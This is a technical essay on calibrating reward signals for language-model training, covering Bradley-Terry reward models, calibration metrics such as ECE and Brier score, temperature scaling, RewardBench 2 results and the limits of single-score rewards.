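# Calibration of Reward Signals: Why Confidence Does Not Carry Across Domains and What a Single Score Leaves Out

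## How reward signals are made and what calibration means

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, in which the model answers prompts, the answers are scored, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and the model being trained is called the policy. Systems also use this kind of score after training, when they sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest.

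Many reward signals are probabilities or can be converted into probabilities with one line of algebra. A reward model may assign a probability of 88% to one response being better than another, and a verifier may assign 95% to an answer being correct. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases assigned 80% turn out true. Ranking answers doesn't require calibration, but calibration matters when the number itself is used to decide, for example, how many more answers to sample or whether a score on a mathematics prompt deserves as much trust as an equal score on a safety prompt.

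### Four sources of reward

Human comparisons supply the first kind of reward. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and mark the one they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such pairs. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. It takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a score $r(x,y)$, which can be any real number and has no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to preferences. It sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 to

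$$p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Only the margin $m = r_1 - r_2$ enters. A margin of 0 corresponds to 0.5, a margin of 1 to 0.73, a margin of 2 to 0.88 and a margin of 4 to 0.98. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, gives the standard training loss over $n$ recorded comparisons, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

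$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to this sum, while a pair that it ranks incorrectly with the same margin adds 2.13. If the model cannot distinguish the pairs in a large set from one another, it gives them all the same margin $m$. When a share $q$ of their labels favour the first response, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$, so a 70% split moves the margin towards 0.85. The loss therefore rewards calibrated probabilities as well as correct rankings, at least on the training data.

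When a machine can check a task's answers, a verifier can replace the annotator. A rule-based verifier is a program that checks a response against a reference answer or a set of unit tests and outputs 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A learned verifier is a model that reads the question and the answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a method for training on preferences, uses a learned verifier to estimate this probability for individual nodes in a chain of reasoning.

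An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses. It takes the prompt, one or two responses and often a list of criteria, and outputs text, such as a mark out of ten or the name of the better response. The developer then converts this text into a number. The judge's training typically doesn't tie a mark of 7 to any particular frequency of any outcome.

A process reward model takes a question and a partial solution, and scores the latest step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of training labels: human annotators, LLM judges, and rollouts. With rollouts, a language model completes the solution many times from the same point, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer.

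The simplest use of any of these scores is best-of-N, which samples N responses, scores each and returns the top one. Beam search applies a process reward model during generation, extending several partial solutions by a step, scoring the extensions and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Both procedures use only the order of the scores, but training also depends on their size. A common objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback is the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. Halving every reward then has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the mean score of the responses sampled for the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides by their standard deviation. This division cancels any common scale factor, but changes in the relative spacing of the scores still affect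 training.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work adopts. A classifier produces a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$, and it is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

When predictions are calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration describes a group of predictions and does not constrain any single one, so a claim of calibration has to specify the group being averaged over.

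Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate good outputs from bad ones, regardless of their numerical values. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Either property can exist without the other. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gives every case the overall base rate can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Conversely, Park and colleagues point out that any monotonic transformation of the true success probability keeps the ranking but changes the calibration. For example, squaring every probability leaves the answers that best-of-N returns unchanged, but turns a true probability of 0.8 into a score of 0.64.

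In a less obvious version of the base-rate case, a scorer recognises how hard a prompt is but cannot tell one answer from another, so it gives every answer the average success rate on that prompt. This scorer is calibrated, and it even discriminates over the whole dataset, because answers to easy prompts score higher and are more often right. But it is useless for choosing among eight answers to one prompt, because all eight get the same score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, reports work in which confidence measures with good overall calibration were often poor at separating right from wrong reasoning on a single question.

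### The event behind the probability

Papers on reward signals report probabilities for one of four target events, but do not always specify which.

| Target event | What the evaluator observes | Signal that people usually read this way |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded label favours this response | One binary label per pair | Preference-trained reward model |
| An annotator drawn at random prefers this response | The share of votes from many annotators | Preference-trained reward model, LLM judge |
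| The answer is correct | A check against a reference answer or tests | Verifier, LLM judge |
| The policy will finish correctly from here | The share of rollouts that succeed | Process reward model |

The probabilities of these events can differ widely. Suppose a hundred mathematics prompts each come with two answers, a long and polished one that is wrong and a terse one that is right. On every prompt, 70% of annotators would pick the polished answer, and a reward model gives it 0.7, which matches the annotator share exactly. If the dataset records the vote of one random annotator per prompt, about 70 of the 100 labels favour the polished answer, and the model is calibrated to the labels too. If the dataset records the majority vote of a large panel, all 100 labels favour the polished answer, and 0.7 is far too low. If the event is correctness, the polished answer is never right, so 0.7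 is far too high.

Measuring the share of annotators who prefer each response is expensive, so evaluators mostly use single labels. *RewardUQ* aims for calibration to the true preference probabilities, but these are unknown in practice, so it measures calibration against binary labels. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) instead tests the probabilities of Bradley-Terry reward models against correctness, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each prompt has four responses and the correct one is the target. This is a fair test of how people use reward models, but a poor result does not necessarily mean that a model misjudged the human preferences it was trained on.

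Park and colleagues define the success probability of a partial solution as the probability that a given language model, continuing from that point, eventually reaches a correct answer. This probability depends on the language model, so a strong one might succeed nine times in ten where a weak one succeeds three times in ten. The process reward model gives the same score in both cases because the text is the same, so it can be calibrated for at most one of the two. Reaching a correct answer is also different from getting the scored step right, because a language model can make an arithmetic mistake, notice it two lines later and still reach the correct answer.

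### Measuring the gap

Scores are continuous, so hardly any two predictions carry exactly the same probability, and the definition of calibration cannot be checked directly. The usual way around this is to sort the predictions into $M$ bins by stated probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

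where $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean stated probability and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction that came true. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, *TUR-DPO* ten. (Preference pairs need extra care, because swapping the two responses flips the label.) ECE is easy to read and easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. As Park and colleagues warn, a predictor that returns the dataset average for every input puts all cases in one bin and scores zero.

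The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i \in \{0,1\}$, closes that loophole:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

If $c$ is the observed frequency among the cases given probability $p$, the expected Brier score is the sum of $\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]$, which is calibration error, and $\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]$, the refinement term, which shrinks as the scorer sorts cases into groups that nearly always or nearly never come true. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Murphy with the classic 1973 version, which has three parts: uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Because of the refinement term, perfect calibration does not normally bring the Brier score to zero, and comparisons between datasets can mislead. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models will fail, notes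 that always forecasting the base rate $q$ gives a score of $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 where half the answers are right and 0.09 where nine in ten are, so a score of 0.12 is good in the first case but worse than the base-rate forecast in the second. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the general point that a complex model can reach a low loss through accuracy rather than calibration.

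The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution she actually believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Absolute error is not proper. If a forecaster believes in a 70% chance and is scored by $|p - y|$, where $p$ is her forecast and $y$ is the outcome, her expected error is $0.7 - 0.4p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, so she scores best by exaggerating. Expected squared error is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The logarithmic loss, which Bradley-Terry training uses, is also strictly proper.

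Trained models come out overconfident even though the training loss rewards accurate probabilities. Guo and colleagues, who studied image and document classifiers, observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. On one image dataset, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss got worse. They do not claim to have established the cause. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) also treats overfitting as only part of the explanation, because theoretical results on logistic regression show calibration moving up and down as models grow. A reward model can face the same pressure, because if each training pair appears with one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss on that pair.

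### Temperature scaling

The most common repair rescales the trained model's output without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides the logits, the raw numbers that go into the final probability function, by one positive constant $T$. For a preference pair, the logit is the margin $m$, so the corrected probability is $\sigma(m/T)$. Platt scaling, an older method, fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ to give $\sigma(am + b)$. For pairs, $b$ must be 0 because swapping the responses changes $m$ to $-m$ and must change the probability $p$ to $1-p$.

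A reward model's margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the higher-scoring response in pairs with this margin is preferred only 70% of the time on fresh data, the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points. The margin that corresponds to 0.70 is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and $2/0.85 \approx 2.36$, so dividing every margin by 2.36 brings these pairs to 0.70. Their Brier score then drops from 0.243 to 0.210. The reduction of 0.033 is the calibration term, $(0.88-0.70)^2$, and the remaining 0.210 is refinement, which no rescaling can change. The log loss falls from 0.73 to 0.61. Before rescaling, it was worse than the 0.69 obtained by predicting 0.5 for every pair, even though the model picked the preferred response 70% of the time.

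Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which preserves their ranking. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a model's predicted class. Because the ranking stays the same, best-of-N returns the same answers before and after scaling. Only methods that use the value of the probability benefit.

Practitioners choose $T$ by minimising the log loss on a held-out calibration set. This is a one-dimensional convex problem, and Mattei and Loureiro show that it has a unique solution as long as the model makes at least one mistake on that set. If the model makes no mistakes, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards certainty, which is a hazard when the set is small. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

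Using one constant for every margin is still a strong assumption. Dividing by 2.36 also lowers the confidence for pairs with a margin of 4 from 0.98 to 0.84, but the model may not be right on 84% of those pairs. Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on chat comparisons may not be right for code.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

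A probability near 0.5 can arise in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself. If two haiku are about equally good and annotators split evenly between them, 0.5 is the right answer, and collecting more labels wouldn't change it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the scorer's limited knowledge. A reward model trained on English conversation may give 0.5 to a pair of Fortran programs even though every expert would pick the first, and training it on more Fortran labels would change that probability.

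One way to separate the two is to train several models on the same data and compare them. For a 0-or-1 label, the variance of the average prediction $\bar{p}$ splits exactly:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{Var}(p_k) + \text{mean of } p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability from model $k$. *RewardUQ* uses the general form of this identity, in which the first term on the right is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If two models both give 0.5, the total of 0.25 is all aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.25, but now 0.16 of it is disagreement between the models and only 0.09 is noise that they expect in the label.

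## Measuring how well calibrated reward models are

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a prompt, the response the annotator chose, and the response the annotator rejected, in that order. If an evaluator keeps this order and uses a reward model to estimate the probability that the first response wins, the correct label is 1 for every pair. A calibrated model then looks badly calibrated, because matching these labels requires a predicted probability of 1 every time.

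### Entering each pair in both orders

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.7 on 70 pairs and 0.3 on another 30. On all 100 pairs it favours one of the two responses with probability 0.7, and the annotator chose the favoured response 70 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The naive calculation uses the chosen response's probability with every label equal to 1. The gap is then 0.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ instead of 0.

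Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, correct this by entering each pair twice, once in the stored order with label 1 and once in reverse order with label 0. Reversing a pair also turns a probability of 0.3 into 0.7, so the 100 pairs become 200 entries in two bins:

| Stated probability that the first response wins | Stored order (label 1) | Reverse order (label 0) | Observed frequency |
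|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |

The stated and observed values now agree in both bins, and the ECE is 0.

Shen and colleagues also describe the slightly different mistake of comparing the probability of the chosen response with whether the model ranked the pair correctly. Every pair above 0.5 then has an accuracy of 1 and every pair below 0.5 has an accuracy of 0, so the same 100 pairs get an ECE of 0.30. By this measure, a model that gives every chosen response a probability of either 1 or 0 has no calibration error, even on the pairs it gets wrong. An older method takes the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and checks whether the favoured response is the chosen one. It gives the same overall ECE as the reversed pairs but covers only the range from 0.5 to 1.

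*RewardUQ* also computes its calibration metrics on a set that includes the reversed pairs. The doubled set still has only 100 independent comparisons, so its size makes the result look more precise than it is. Half of its labels are 1, so a scorer that gives 0.5 to everything has an ECE of zero on any preference dataset doubled this way.

### From pairs to rankings

Best-of-N compares more than two responses at once, so the relevant probability is that a given response is the best of all N. *Calibrated Preference Learning*, which Santo Thies and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the definition of calibration from pairs to rankings. Let $\Pi$ be the ranking that people actually give to a set of items in context $X$, and let $h(X)$ be the model's predicted distribution over all possible rankings. The model is full-rank calibrated if, for every distribution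 $p$ that it can predict and every ranking $\pi$,

$$\Pr(\Pi = \pi \mid h(X) = p) = p[\pi].$$

In other words, if we collect all the cases with the same predicted distribution, each ranking occurs with its predicted frequency.

Adding up the probabilities of several rankings gives weaker kinds of calibration. Pairwise calibration concerns the total probability of all rankings that place one item above another, while top-1 calibration concerns the total probability of all rankings that place a given item first. Thies and colleagues prove that full-rank calibration implies both. The converse fails, and they give a counterexample with three items, here called A, B and C:

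| Ranking, best first | True frequency | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A ranks above B in three of the rankings, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. These add up to 1/2, matching the true frequency, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Every pairwise probability is therefore calibrated, even though the model gives two of the rankings twice their true frequency and the other four half of it. The top-1 probabilities are also wrong. The model gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first, but B comes first 1/3 of the time.

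A reward model with one score per response could not make this prediction. Pairwise probabilities of 1/2 require three equal scores, and equal scores make all six rankings equally likely. But it can make the reverse mistake. Suppose a third of annotators rank a short, a medium and a long answer from shortest to longest, a third rank them from longest to shortest, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Annotators split evenly on each pair, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score is calibrated on pairs. It also implies that each answer is the favourite of a third of annotators, when only one in six would put the medium answer first.

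Thies and colleagues found a related problem in real data, including 170 rankings of six German political parties. A method that predicts each pair separately had the best pairwise calibration of those they compared, but its calibration became poor when they converted its pairwise probabilities into a single weight per item, the form a reward model uses.

### The design of RewardBench 2

To test reward models, Thies and colleagues needed prompts with more than two responses and a known best one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides these. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and in five of them each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets a point if it scores the correct response highest, so guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions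 that people asked chatbots, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

| Category | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart | How the builders checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
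| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the other three comply with | Written criteria and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | It stays on the question | They checked the construction method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct | Manual check |

Accuracy varies widely between categories. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Malik and colleagues' published results, picked the correct response on 98.4% of Focus prompts and 96.7% of Safety prompts, but only 77.6% of Math prompts and 66.3% of Precise Instruction Following prompts.

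The Ties category has a different structure. One of its prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The category's score therefore combines a check of that ranking with a check that the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that gives red 5.0, violet 1.2 and brown 1.0 passes the first check but fails the second, because violet leads brown by only 0.2 while red leads violet by 3.8.

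Malik and colleagues describe Ties as a test of whether a model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. Here, calibration refers to how the scores are spaced, not to whether probabilities match frequencies. Thies and colleagues left Ties out of their calibration test because its prompts can have more than four responses and more than one correct answer. Top-1 probabilities must sum to 1, so a model that scored the seven colours of the rainbow equally, and far above every other answer, would give each a probability of about 0.14, even though each is certainly correct.

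The same difficulty limits how well the results carry over to best-of-N sampling. In RewardBench 2, exactly one of the four responses is correct. But when a policy samples four solutions to a mathematics problem, all or none of them may be correct, so a calibrated probability that a solution is the best of the four does not indicate whether it is correct.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

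To turn four scores into top-1 probabilities, *Calibrated Preference Learning* uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Each item has a positive weight. The model draws the first place with probabilities proportional to the weights, removes the winner, and repeats the draw among the remaining items. With two items this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the weight of a response is the exponential of its score. For four responses with scores $r_1$ to $r_4$,

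$$\Pr(i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The paper's appendix prints the formula with the rewards themselves in place of the exponentials, which works only if the rewards are already positive weights.)

Thies and colleagues applied this method to every Bradley-Terry reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They excluded two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs do not work as Plackett-Luce weights. The five remaining categories hold 1,763 prompts, and each prompt contributes four probabilities, one of them for the correct response. For each reward model, they pooled all the probabilities, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed one ECE.

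Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The ranking of models by ECE correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but some models did better on one measure than on the other. The correlation may exist partly because higher accuracy by itself can reduce an overconfident model's calibration error. If two models give their top choices an average probability of 0.95, and one is right 75% of the time and the other 85%, the second is both more accurate and better calibrated, even if neither gives lower probabilities to its wrong choices. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that accurate models also estimate their uncertainty well.

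Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Each correlation relates models' rank by ECE, computed over all categories together, to their accuracy in one category. The strong correlation for Safety therefore means that models with a low overall ECE tend to be accurate on Safety prompts. The correlations don't show whether the models' probabilities match the observed frequencies within any single category, including Safety and Math.

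Thies and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because quality varies by degree in some categories but not in others. Responses can be more or less on topic, or more or less safe, so a reward model's confidence can rise gradually with their quality, but in mathematics and precise instruction following, one small slip makes the whole response wrong. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, category size. Focus and Safety supply 945 of the 1,763 prompts, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply 343, so the two larger categories have more influence on the pooled ECE. Accuracy is also noisier when measured on 160 prompts than on 495, and noise weakens a correlation.

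Calibration errors for each category would settle the matter, but Thies and colleagues do not report them, and nobody else appears to have published them for these models. The closest figures come from *DualEval* (2026), a method that estimates the abilities of language models and the difficulty of questions together. Its ECE on held-out data was 0.04 to 0.07 across coding, mathematics and miscellaneous questions. However, DualEval predicts whether a particular language model will answer a particular question correctly, so these figures are weak evidence about reward models.

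### Comparing published errors

Other papers report an ECE for a reward model, usually a single overall figure, but their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on conversations between users and chatbots, reports an ECE of 2.76%. The researchers fitted Platt scaling to the score margins on half of a benchmark and measured the error on the other half, so the figure measures how well calibrated a corrected model is on data similar to that used to correct it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 5.18% for its best model and 26.72% for the baseline, but its probabilities are for whether a response is bad, normal or good.

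The form of the labels can change measured calibration even when the predictions stay the same. In *DualEval*, predicted preference probabilities had an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 against graded targets, such as a 60% preference for one response. Rounding each target to a win or a loss raised the ECE to between 0.07 and 0.16. For example, a prediction of 0.6 that matches its target exactly is 0.4 too low once the target is rounded to 1.

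### Label noise and the weaknesses of ECE

A 2024 experiment shows how a low ECE can mislead. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the pairs swapped, the models still kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their calibration appeared to improve. For a model trained on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the ECE on the original RewardBench fell from 0.183 with no pairs swapped to 0.086 with 30% swapped.

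The Bradley-Terry loss explains why this can happen. If 30% of labels are flipped, a response that every annotator would choose wins only 70% of the recorded comparisons, so the loss pulls its probability towards 0.7 instead of 1. Flipped labels reduce overconfidence, much as temperature scaling does, but by damaging the training data. Shen and colleagues found that the models' probabilities clustered around 0.5 as the noise increased. When 50% of labels are flipped, they carry no information, and the loss is lowest for a model that gives 0.5 to every pair.

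ECE does not penalise a reward model that cannot tell better responses from worse ones, but the Brier score does. Suppose one model favours a response with probability 0.9 on every pair and is right 80% of the time, while another always gives 0.5. The first has an ECE of 0.10 and the second has an ECE of 0, yet only the first helps choose between responses. Their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.25, and since lower is better, the Brier score correctly ranks the first model higher.

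The two measures can also disagree about less extreme models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty in small reward models for simulated robots. On the task used to measure calibration, the paper's own method had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of separately trained models had a lower Brier score. Which method looks best can therefore depend on whether a paper reports only ECE or both measures.

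ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might favour a response with probability 0.62 on each of 50 pairs and be right on 72% of them, then favour a response with probability 0.68 on each of another 50 and be right on 58%. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average probability and the average accuracy are both 0.65, so the error is zero. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.65, the error is 0.10.

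Narrower bins hold fewer pairs, which makes the measurement noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 20 pairs, the observed frequency will differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 on average, purely by chance. With 500 pairs, the average gap is below 0.02. This noise would seriously hinder measuring calibration separately on the 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts, since ten evenly filled bins would hold only 16 prompts each. Park and colleagues mention a variant called average calibration error, which gives every bin equal weight and so makes sparsely filled bins matter even more.

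When each pair is also counted in reverse, an odd number of bins hides miscalibration near 0.5. With 15 bins of equal width, the middle bin runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. Each pair in it contributes a probability $p$ with label 1 and a probability $1-p$ with label 0, so the average probability and the average label are both exactly 0.5. The bin's error is therefore always zero, even if the slightly favoured response wins 90% of the time. An even number of bins avoids this.

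ECE becomes uninformative for long rankings. Five items have 120 possible rankings and fifteen have more than a trillion, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny and differs little from the true frequency in absolute terms. If a model assigns 0.00001 to a ranking with a true frequency of 0.00002, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the mistake adds almost nothing to the ECE. *Calibrated Preference Learning* recommends measuring pairwise calibration first and moving on to longer rankings only if that error is acceptable. A pairwise ECE above about 0.1 rules out good calibration on longer rankings, because full-rank calibration would imply pairwise calibration.

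Finally, errors in different categories can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a reward model gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 on 300 safety prompts and 100 mathematics prompts, and is right on 270 of the safety prompts and 50 of the mathematics prompts. Overall, it is right on 320 of the 400 prompts, or 80%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the stated probability is 10 percentage points too low for safety and 30 points too high for mathematics.

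## What a single score leaves out

To correct the probabilities for safety and mathematics separately, a developer would need to know how much to trust the reward model on each prompt. But a standard reward model outputs only one number per response, and Bradley-Terry training does not fully determine what that number means.

### Scores have no fixed zero

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a mathematics question at 5 and 3, and two poems at 1 and -1. The margin is 2 in both cases, so the model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.88 in both. If we add 10 to both poems' scores, they become 11 and 9, but the margin is still 2 and the training loss doesn't change. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, this works for any constant $c(x)$, even a different one for every prompt $x$, because it cancels:

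$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

A score of 5 therefore states no probability, and a mathematics answer that outscores a poem is not necessarily the better response.

The offset is harmless when a system only compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N returns the same answers with or without it, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards differing only by a per-prompt offset lead to the same optimal policy. The offset matters when a developer compares scores across different prompts, for example by accepting every answer that scores above 3 or by sending the lowest-scoring answers in a mixed batch to a human.

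More data of the usual kind wouldn't fix the offsets. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites the classical result that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items, up to one shared constant, if a chain of recorded wins leads from every item to every other. Preference datasets rarely meet this condition, because annotators compare poems with poems and code with code. In practice, a single network produces all the scores, so similar responses get similar scores and the offsets are not random, but the loss does not depend on whether the offsets are sensible.

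The scale of the margin is also ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator's attention as a multiplier on the log-odds of their choice. A margin of 1 could come from careful annotators who see a small difference, or from half-attentive ones who see a difference twice as large, and comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two cases. So the margin can give the right probability that annotators pick a response without showing how much better that response is.

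### Three meanings of a zero margin

A margin of zero can describe three different situations.

| Situation | What more votes would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Ties, or random choices if annotators have to pick one | Return either, such as the cheaper one |
| Annotators have strong, opposite preferences | Firm votes, split evenly | Ask the user, or offer both |
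| The prompt is unlike anything in the training data | Possibly a near-unanimous preference | Collect labels, or pass the case to a person |

One prompt in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better, one with 356 words and the other with 53. Asking the user how much detail they want would resolve the disagreement, while collecting more votes would only confirm it.

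If annotators have to choose a side, a tie and a split both produce a 50% vote. Response times might help tell them apart, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this on MultiPref, using agreement between annotators as a stand-in for preference strength, and found a correlation with response time of only -0.05, or -0.08 within individual annotators. But agreement is a poor stand-in here, because people with strong preferences can still disagree with each other. The result doesn't settle whether response times could tell ties from splits.

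Reward models often give two responses clearly different scores even when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in another dataset, HelpSteer2. They trained one reward model to predict the annotators' combined 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. The average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong, opposite preferences.

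They also tested whether a small margin reliably indicates disagreement between annotators. For reward models with a single score, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. One reason may be that agreed ties get smaller margins than split pairs, so a small margin is more likely to indicate a tie. Taking the majority vote makes the problem worse, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference then produce the same label. But the Bradley-Terry models did no better when trained on every annotator's vote. Reward models that output a distribution reached 0.55 to 0.65, better than chance but still weak.

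When a prompt is unfamiliar, the margin could take any value, so a large one is no more trustworthy than a small one. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, suggest discarding or penalising responses with highly uncertain rewards, whether the uncertainty comes from the annotators or the model. This keeps unreliable scores out of training and loses almost nothing when the responses are tied, but dropping unfamiliar prompts leaves the policy untrained on the prompts where new labels would improve the reward model most.

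### Why point estimates are overconfident

A margin can be right on average and still give an overconfident probability. For example, the true margin for a pair might be equally likely to be 5 or -1. A reward model that outputs the average, 2, gives the favoured response a probability of 0.88. But the two possible margins give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.63. The logistic function is nearly flat above 2, so raising the margin from 2 to 5 adds only 0.11 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to -1 removes 0.61.

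The same happens with a continuous spread. If the true margin $M$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 2$ and standard deviation $s = 3$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(M)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right) \approx 0.72.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is 0.87, almost the same as the point estimate. Temperature scaling cannot make both corrections, because it maps every margin of 2 to the same probability. If it were fitted to an equal mixture of these two kinds of pair, it would give both about 0.79, too low for the pairs with the smaller standard deviation and too high for the others.

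### When the mean is enough

In this example, the spread lowered the model's confidence but didn't change which response it favoured. This suggests a strong objection to reporting uncertainty at all, since a system that only maximises expected reward needs just the mean. If one response has an expected reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 1.9 with a standard deviation of 3, the system should pick the first.

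The argument also applies to training. A policy's expected reward is the average of its responses' expected rewards, weighted by how often it gives each response, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't involve the reward. Replacing every reward distribution with its mean therefore leaves the objective unchanged. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues for reward distributions but still treats the mean as the correct choice for a risk-neutral system and, in its formulation, as nearly optimal when the penalty is heavy.

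It also does not matter in itself if the winner's score is too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies selection in randomised experiments, notes that regret, the loss compared with picking the best option, depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value.

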